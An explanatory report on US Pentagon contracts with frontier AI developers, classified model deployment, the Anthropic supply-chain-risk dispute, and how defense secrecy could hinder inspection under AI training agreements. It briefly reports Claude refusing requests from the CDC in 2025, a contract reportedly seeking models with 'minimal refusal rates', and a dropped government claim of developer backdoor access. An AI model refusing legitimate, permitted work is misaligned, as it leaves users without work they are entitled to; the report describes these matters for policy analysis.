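# Classified defense contracts at commercial AI companies and the inspection of their facilities

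## Why defense work matters to the inspection of AI facilities

Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models have taken contracts from the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. They have made government versions of their models and put some of them on classified networks, which are government networks that carry secret information and have no connection to the public internet. During the same period, some researchers have argued that states should agree to limit the training of dangerous AI systems and send inspectors to check on one another.

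Both developments involve the same few companies, known as frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and their closest rivals. They may also involve the same buildings. If a commercial data center hosts secret military work, a government could cite national security to keep inspectors out, and the agreement could not be checked where the most powerful models are made. How serious this problem is depends on where the secret work happens, which in turn depends on how companies make and run a model.

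### Training, inference and weights

A model consists of its weights, up to trillions of numbers that together determine how it responds. Training produces these weights. Tens of thousands of chips process enormous quantities of text, code and images, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the chips adjust the weights toward whatever succeeded. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them on one campus, or on a few connected by very fast links. Inference means running a finished model. The chips use the weights to compute an answer to each request, without changing the weights.

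Training a model takes far more hardware than running one. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, estimated that training the most powerful models of that year took roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A good AI chip of the time performed perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a single chip would have needed almost 800 years and 25,000 chips about twelve days. Developers have since done much larger training runs. A finished model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It fits on an ordinary disk, so it is easy to move, and one or two servers can run it.

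The Pentagon can use a frontier model without any of its work taking place where the model was trained, because the developer copies the weights to a secure data center elsewhere. Developers customarily train and run models at separate sites, but the hardware doesn't require this. The same chips can do both, so a hall that serves customers one month may train a new model the next.

### Secret information and secure computers

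US classification applies to information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels according to how much disclosure could damage national security: confidential (damage), secret (serious damage) and top secret (exceptionally grave damage). Some material is also restricted to a list of named people, so a top-secret clearance alone does not give access to it. The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. (Data on the design of nuclear weapons fall under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act.) A model that a company trains with its own money on its own data does not start out classified, and selling a copy to the Pentagon does not by itself make the original classified.

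The Pentagon uses a second scale, the Impact Levels, for cloud computing. It grades a computing environment, meaning the machines, the network and the staff who run them, by the most sensitive data the environment may hold.

| Impact Level | What the environment may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified material of low sensitivity |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personal or export-controlled data |
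| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret |
| 7 | A semi-official label for data more restricted than level 6 allows |

The Pentagon merged Impact Levels 1 and 3 into neighboring levels years ago. Of the remaining levels, only 6 and 7 matter for inspection, because nothing below them is classified. When a company announces that its model has reached Impact Level 6, readers learn how sensitive the model's data may be, but not whose building houses the machines. A cloud company can run a level 6 environment in one group of data centers and rent ordinary computing to the public from another.

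### Why anyone would want inspectors

The case for inspection starts with the risk that companies and states racing to build advanced AI first will not take the time to develop safeguards or test them. An agreement to limit training could relieve the pressure, but each party would worry that another was secretly training a stronger model. Wasil and colleagues argue that states are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. They say a verification method should be very unlikely to miss a violation and should detect it before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

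Satellites and power readings can help find large data centers, which are hard to hide, but it is much harder to establish from a distance what the chips inside are doing. Power use gives a rough estimate of the total computation, which might expose a very large violation but would probably miss a smaller one. For that reason, three of the ten verification methods that Wasil and colleagues describe depend on people entering data centers, chip factories and developers' offices.

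Their argument applies to a future in which governments already accept that advanced AI poses serious risks to global security, and they concede that states may find on-site inspection intrusive and a threat to sovereignty. Not every agreement needs inspection, because states readily sign unverifiable promises when keeping them requires little sacrifice. A limit on training would require them to give up a great deal of money and perhaps military strength, so the temptation to cheat would create a demand for inspectors.

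Secrecy hinders some kinds of inspectors more than others. One kind is an official of a foreign state, like the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's missiles under nuclear arms treaties. A government with secrets in the building has the most reason to object to this kind, because the inspector works for a state it is keeping those secrets from.

An international body may send its own staff to inspect facilities, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. These inspectors answer to the organization, and the host state usually has some say in who is sent. Most are still foreigners, however, and the host may suspect that they will pass what they learn to their home governments.

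The remaining kind of inspection is domestic, carried out by a government institute that tests models or by an outside evaluator whom the company appoints. It is already planned in the United States. On 3 December 2026 the White House met six companies that had signed its AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the year and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Classified work is a much smaller obstacle to domestic inspection, because the government can give an American auditor a security clearance. But an auditor whom OpenAI hires reports to OpenAI and perhaps to Washington, so Beijing has no reason to trust what it learns from the audit. Washington would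 have the same problem with a Chinese auditor in a Chinese laboratory.

### The claim as a chain

The worry that defense work will shut inspectors out sounds like a single claim. It takes five steps:

1. A frontier developer signs a contract with the Pentagon.
2. The developer adapts a model for government use.
3. The adapted model runs at a particular place.
4. That place acquires security status.
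5. A government cites the status to refuse an inspection.

A defense contract impedes inspection of an AI company's facilities only if several conditions hold, and any of them can fail. The contract may involve no classified work, and even the eight agreements that the Pentagon reached with technology companies in May 2026 establish only the first condition. The Pentagon may use an existing model without further training, with changes only to the company's usage rules. The model may run on government premises, which leaves the developer's buildings unaffected. If it runs at a commercial site, the security status may cover only one room. A government that could cite that status to refuse access may choose not to, or may have signed a treaty that obliges it to offer inspectors another way to get the information they need.

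The third and fourth links matter most. An inspector who wants to know whether a company is training a forbidden model has to see the training campus, but probably does not need to see a secure hall that only runs finished models. Secret work would therefore interfere with the inspection much more if it were done on the training campus than if it were limited to inference in a remote government data center, where it would have little effect.

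A state does not have to give foreign inspectors access to a private data center unless it has agreed to, so today the United States or China could refuse without a reason. There are only two situations in which defense work could give a government grounds for refusal that it would otherwise lack. The government may be negotiating an inspection agreement and want certain sites left out, or it may have signed one and want to keep inspectors away from a site the agreement covers.

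### Where the United States and China stand

Neither situation has arisen between the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, but their governments have begun to talk about AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for the technology, to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November. China's State Council used the same wording but kept the term AI. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House also maintained that the two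 leaders had agreed to use the new name.

The US-China AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. In a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry named Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the dialogue's leaders and said a first session had already taken place. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

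Bessent went somewhat further on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has come closer to discussing inspection, but such an exchange would still fall short of it, because two states can compare testing methods while each tests only its own models in its own facilities.

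Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The evidence for this agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. Trump did speak afterwards of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

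It is equally unclear what the promise would require. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike, and found no answer from the administration. It also cited a precedent, the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding, if Bessent has described it correctly, covers much more than that decision.

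No known agreement between the two governments since September provides for inspection. Their published statements on the dialogue and the channel do not mention inspectors, declaration of sites or access to data centers. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. There are also no known reports of a separate November session of the dialogue, where such details might have come up.

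Politics also makes inspections look unlikely. After the summit, Trump told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. But he has also declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported, which would presumably include an international inspectorate. For now Washington tries to limit Chinese AI by controlling what China can buy and rent, which doesn't require opening American facilities to outsiders. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power.

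If the Shenzhen understanding ever had inspectors, they would have to examine how armed forces use finished models, which would require access to command systems and classified networks. Secrecy would obstruct them there regardless of what contracts the frontier developers had signed. Inspectors checking a limit on training would instead visit the commercial campuses, where the developers' defense work could affect inspections if the security status extends to those sites.

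## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier developers

The large contracts date from 2025, but the companies had to change their rules first. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. Google dropped a similar pledge the following year, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recounts. Neither change committed the company to defense work.

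Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, but until 4 November 2024 its terms forbade military use. On that date, it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for armed forces and intelligence services. They do not need a contract with Meta to use the models under this exception. An agency can download the weights and run them on any machines it chooses, so the work does not involve Meta's facilities.

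Three days later Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced that they would supply Anthropic's model Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Palantir built Claude into its own software, which ran on AWS servers in an Impact Level 6 environment, and the agencies dealt with Palantir rather than directly with Anthropic. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks.

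From 2025 the Pentagon also made agreements with the developers directly.

| Date | Company | Ceiling | Length | Legal form | Work promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI | $200 million | One or two years (accounts differ) | Prototype other transaction agreement | Prototype AI tools for combat and administration |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | $200 million | Two years | Prototype other transaction agreement | Prototype AI tools across the armed forces |
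| July 2025 | Google and xAI | $200 million each | Two years | Probably the same | The same |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Amendment to the 2025 agreement | Use of its models on classified networks |
| May 2026 | SpaceX (including xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Deployment at Impact Levels 6 and 7 |

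### The four awards of 2025

OpenAI won the first direct award. In its contract notice of 16 June 2025, the Pentagon expected most of the work to take place in the Washington area and to finish in July 2026. It committed slightly less than $2 million at the outset and could spend up to $200 million under the agreement, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what OpenAI received.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the award. On 14 July the office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI and listed OpenAI's alongside them (CDAO, 2025). It wanted the four companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of only answering questions. Bowden (2025) reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* that all four contracts ran for two years. The earlier end date in OpenAI's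 notice may have applied only to a first phase.

The armed forces could already use these models under contracts that the developers had not signed. In the same release, the office mentioned an Army platform that offers a selection of the models, and several military data systems with models built in. One of these systems was the Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates and the Pentagon uses to organize intelligence.

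### Other transaction agreements

OpenAI's notice and Anthropic's announcement each describe the company's award as a prototype "other transaction agreement". The Pentagon did not state the legal form of the Google and xAI awards, but The Intercept found important provisions repeated in all four, so those two are probably of the same type.

"Other transactions" are so named because Congress allowed the Pentagon to enter transactions other than procurement contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Congress later allowed the Pentagon to use them for prototypes with military value, usually on the condition that a company without much history of conventional defense contracting takes a significant part in the work. Congress wanted to attract companies that would not accept the ordinary rules.

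Most of the rules for ordinary defense contracts are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which prescribes how agencies hold competitions, check prices and divide up rights in inventions and data. An other transaction agreement is exempt from nearly all of it. The developer does not have to adopt government accounting standards or certify its costs, and it can negotiate who owns the results. Losing bidders also have less recourse, because the Government Accountability Office, which hears protests over ordinary contracts, will consider only whether the Pentagon was entitled to use this kind of agreement. If the prototype succeeds and the Pentagon chose the developer competitively, it can order full production from the same company without another competition.

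The exemption covers only procurement law, so a company that handles classified information under such an agreement must still follow the government's rules for protecting it.

The agreements also make it harder for outsiders to learn what a company has promised. The government rarely publishes ordinary contracts in full either, but most of their clauses are standard text that anyone can look up. The parties to an other transaction agreement can write their own clauses, so an outsider has to see the document to know what it says. The Pentagon can also withhold the proposals, business plans and technical information that a company submitted in confidence for five years, even under the Freedom of Information Act. If one of the agreements restricted who may enter a company's site, the public would probably not know.

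### What the released documents contain

The Intercept sued for the documents with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and in September 2026 it described more than 400 pages of them. They consist of the four 2025 agreements and later amendments, many heavily redacted, and include one contract for the use of OpenAI's models on classified networks. When it published, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

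All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to combat. The tools that the Pentagon now runs on classified networks are based on these prototypes. The Pentagon expected the exchange with the companies to allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It later added items to the list of what it was buying, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

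Under the agreements, the Pentagon and the companies share information with each other. The Pentagon may give the companies briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, as well as "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", which are collections of test tasks used to measure how well a model does a particular job. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on how their models perform and forecast what future models will be able to do. Google also agreed to brief officials, in both classified and unclassified settings, on how US adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies join the Pentagon in crisis simulations.

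Of these exchanges, the shared test data could matter most to an inspector. If the test tasks are secret, company staff can work on them only in approved places and on approved machines, so a developer that wanted to test every new model against them might want an approved site near its engineers. The reported clause permits the Pentagon to share test data, but The Intercept's account does not establish that it has shared any secret test data, or where company staff would have used it.

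Company staff seem to be moving toward the military. Under OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, the company embeds engineers with the armed forces to help them use its models. These engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the developers and their staff were far more closely integrated with the Pentagon's AI work than people had understood. The documents support her claim for people and information, but they contain much less evidence that buildings are integrated, because placing an engineer at a military headquarters does not change the company's own site.

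Neither of The Intercept's two reports on the documents mentions a clause about company buildings, facility clearances or data centers. This is only weak evidence that no such clause exists, because a reporter summarizing 400 pages for the public might well leave out a paragraph on site security. The redactions also cover the later deliverables and a section of OpenAI's amendment on "System Oversight", and the Pentagon can put security requirements for classified work in separate documents. As far as anyone has reported, the released papers show a close working relationship but no sign that it has changed the legal status of a training campus.

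The documents caused a separate dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quoted a version of OpenAI's contract that required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines a request, typically on safety grounds.

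OpenAI denied that it had ever accepted this language and called the document an early draft from the Pentagon. The government's lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later told The Intercept that it was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. But the Pentagon also denied that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. The version signed on 27 February keeps the heading about mission models, but the government redacted the text beneath it. OpenAI evidently agreed to something under that heading, but it remains unproven whether it agreed to fewer refusals.

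### The break with Anthropic

Before it lost its defense work, Anthropic was more involved in classified work than its rivals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this history, most of which is undisputed. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. After 18 months of vetting, it had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. Anthropic's usage policy for this work permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

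These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, and it had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model. Inspectors visiting Anthropic would therefore learn little about what the military does with Claude.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

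Anthropic objected partly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans from them. When they met on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns understandable but refused to let a supplier have a veto over the Pentagon. The two men disagreed more about who should decide on lawful uses that Anthropic considered unsafe than about what Claude could do.

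Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and shut it out of defense work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

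Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could no longer do business with the company, even outside military work. On 3 March Hegseth made a formal determination under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude risky suppliers of information technology. As *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes, the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in Pentagon work.

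The ban on contractors threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue than the loss of its own award. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company presented evidence in court of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

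### Anthropic's replacements

OpenAI took over part of Anthropic's role within hours. Late on 27 February its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to deploy the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reported that he said the agreement respected OpenAI's prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed", but The Intercept obtained a document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, that indicates they had agreed on expanded terms three weeks before Anthropic's exclusion.

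The two companies' public positions were close, so it is not obvious why the Pentagon accepted one and expelled the other. The Intercept attributes the difference to OpenAI's agreement, which it says, as drafted, ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. OpenAI insists that the signed text excludes mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the section on oversight is blacked out. Google and xAI soon reached follow-up agreements for classified networks.

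On 1 May the Pentagon, using the name War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". It did not disclose the agreements' value, duration or legal form. It said the companies would "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at Impact Levels 6 and 7, but did not specify whether those resources were software, staff, machines or buildings. That is the most important omission for working out which sites might become closed to inspectors.

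Among the signatories, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, had held awards since 2025. Reflection is a start-up that develops models, while Nvidia is known mainly for designing the chips that train and run them. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out computing power from their own data centers, and Microsoft and Amazon also develop models. The Pentagon was thus buying from companies that make models and from companies with secure places to run them. This would allow it to keep classified work away from the training campuses, although the announcement does not show that it has done so.

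Congress also had little information about the agreements. In a letter of 2 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had announced them with virtually no details of their terms. She asked what safeguards they contained against misuse, particularly since the military was using AI in the war with Iran.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The California case concerned a procurement statute for national security systems, and the case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit concerned the 2018 act. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's AI supply during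 a war.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had acted without first giving it a fair chance to respond, and had gone beyond the statute. By then the government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic might have backdoor access to Claude after installation. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody can fully examine. It still claimed that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's behavior. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, and officials had kept negotiating after the ban, telling the company "we are very close here". The government was also discussing joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's newer model.

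She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. She wrote that it was free to choose another supplier, and both sides accepted this. But it could not punish a company under a law meant to address sabotage by adversaries.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 act applies where someone could sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that words like "sabotage" implied a bad motive, which it plainly lacked. Judge Gregory Katsas disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks (*D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's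 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The two courts interpreted some of the same facts differently. Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin considered this a minor problem because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit counted past refusals against the company, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory send updates, even though the government no longer claimed that the company could tamper with a deployed copy.

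The rulings interpret two different statutes, so they are compatible on that point, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. They are harder to reconcile on the Constitution because the D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. In practice, the Pentagon needed only one valid designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors to treat the ban as fully in force and warned that the government could use the same reasoning against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans.

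That warning applies to every frontier developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The ruling makes a developer's training choices a legitimate security concern for the Pentagon. However, the 2018 act only lets the Pentagon stop buying a product and keep it out of its contractors' work. The act does not give the Pentagon control over the building where the developer trains the model, or authority to turn away a third party's inspectors.

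On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed decisions that favored the executive.

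### How quickly the defense role ended

On 24 February, Anthropic was a cleared supplier in the middle of a negotiation. By 4 March, it had received formal notice of its exclusion. Removing Claude took much longer. Hegseth had set a six-month limit for this on 27 February. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Claude in that war.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that an estimated 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, some two weeks after the deadline (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the work on Maven had moved months earlier, to newer OpenAI models and xAI's Grok, and the rest would move by the end of the month.

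It apparently took longer than that. After the September ruling, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, for intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. MeriTalk received the same statement, and its *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that use ended eight months after the designation.

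Michael was more guarded in a CNBC interview on 20 November. When the interviewer asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses, though an offhand reply is weak evidence against two official statements.

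Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay came from how deeply Palantir's Maven depended on Claude. She said such models "are not just plug and play". Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon now wants several suppliers so that it can switch between them, which may make the next removal faster.

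A company's status as a defense supplier can change within days, so an inspection agreement would have to tie any exemption to the work done in a particular room or building, and fix the list of such places at a known date. A treaty that exempted the sites of all defense suppliers would have exempted Anthropic's in January 2026 but probably not by the end of the year, with no change in what the company did at its data centers. The exemption could also expand quickly. The Pentagon signed OpenAI up for classified networks on the day it expelled Anthropic, and added more companies in May with a single announcement. A government that wanted to shield a particular campus from inspectors could quickly give its owner a defense contract.

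Anthropic's later history also suggests that its commercial business did not depend on the Pentagon. It kept developing models after its exclusion, and in November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, about ten thousand times the ceiling of its 2025 award. Defense contracts that small relative to a developer's value give it little commercial reason to reorganize its training campuses around military secrecy, although a government might want it to do so for other reasons.

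## Government versions of the models and the use of classified data

A developer that takes on classified work has to install its model on a network that isn't connected to its own. The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, according to its announcement *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). (A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers.) Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that company representatives arrived that May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the model, o3.

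Over the next few months, a commercial model ended up on a classified machine that three weapons laboratories share, though accounts differ slightly. Vox reported that scientists used the model for general research until Venado moved to a secure network in August. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the move had happened "earlier this year" and that the machine was now running o3.

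OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April, so there is no reason to think its weights contained government secrets. The guards were presumably protecting the company's property, since anyone who copied the weights could have run the model without OpenAI.

### From the training campus to the classified network

Other models go through much the same steps, though some developers skip the second.

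| Step | Where it happens | Does it need classified information? |
|---|---|---|
| Train the weights | Developer's training campus | No |
| Adapt the model for government users | Developer's machines or a secure site | Only if the training examples are secret |
| Copy the weights | From a commercial machine to a secure one | No |
| Install the model | Secure site | Rarely, but staff usually need clearances |
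| Test it | Both | Only for tests on secret tasks or data |
| Approve it | Government offices | Sometimes, for details of the network |
| Use it | Secure site | Yes |
| Update it | New weights come from the developer | No, but reports of faults may be secret |

Engineers call the separation between a classified network and the internet an air gap. Staff carry the weights across it on a disk or send them over a link whose hardware passes data in only one direction. They calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, on each side, and if the two match, the weights have arrived unaltered. The original stays where it was, and its legal status does not change. The disk usually has to remain at the secure site, because staff treat anything that has been connected to a secret system as secret.

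Moving data out of a classified system is much harder than moving it in. A log of officials' requests or a bug report that quotes a document may contain secrets, so someone with the right authority has to review such material before it can leave.

Testing and approval can take months. A government official has to accept the remaining security risks and authorize the system before anyone uses it. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply ChatGPT for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon approved it for unclassified work at the end of August, after months of security testing, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Updates have to cross the air gap again and may need new tests, so a classified copy can easily fall behind the commercial model.

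A model can process a secret document without learning from it, because computing an answer does not change the model's weights. The chips hold the document in temporary memory during the computation. The requests, answers and logs contain the secrets, and they stay at the secure site. A developer can therefore support a great deal of classified work without any secrets reaching the machines where it trains its next model.

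### What the developers changed

The term "government version" can mean a model with different weights from the commercial one, or the same model running on separate machines.

Claude Gov is the clearest example of a model changed for government use. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists four improvements: the models refuse less often when handling classified material, understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in languages important to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Anthropic limited access to users in classified environments, and a person familiar with the product said it could run at the top secret level, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

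Anthropic said it had built the models based on feedback from government customers, but its announcement did not describe the training data. None of the four improvements strictly requires secret data. A developer could train for them on declassified reports, public texts in the relevant languages and invented documents with classification markings. Claude Gov therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic brought classified data onto its training machines.

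OpenAI's first government product, ChatGPT Gov, differed from ordinary ChatGPT mainly in its hosting. From January 2025, an agency could run it in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the agency controlled security and access. Sandia National Laboratories, another of the weapons laboratories, has similarly set up a separate copy of ChatGPT in its own Azure cloud so that employees can ask sensitive but unclassified questions (Sandia National Laboratories, *SandiaAI chat*).

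The military's version of ChatGPT is called ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI agreed to remove many of its usual restrictions on users for GenAI.mil, although some guardrails remained, according to *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. Google and xAI had already struck similar deals. It is unclear whether the companies changed only their usage rules or also trained the models to behave differently.

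Google's Gemini for Government became the first product on GenAI.mil in December 2025. Google also offers Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, hardware that a customer can run in its own building without a connection to the internet or to Google. Google has said that the US government authorized this hardware for secret and top-secret work. The version of Gemini that runs on it may be the same model that other customers use.

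When xAI launched Grok for Government in July 2025, it offered some customers custom national security models and help from engineers with security clearances. The company did not explain how the custom models would differ from ordinary Grok. The version on GenAI.mil is called Starshield AI, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

| Version | Documented change | Where it runs | Most sensitive data |
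|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Fewer refusals; better with defense documents, languages and cybersecurity data | Classified networks, through partners | Reportedly top secret |
| ChatGPT Gov | Hosting | Agency's own Azure cloud | Sensitive unclassified |
| ChatGPT Mil | Fewer user restrictions; a selected set of features | GenAI.mil | Impact Level 5 |
| o3 at Los Alamos | Hosting | Venado | Classified |
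| Gemini for Government | Fewer user restrictions | GenAI.mil | Impact Level 5 |
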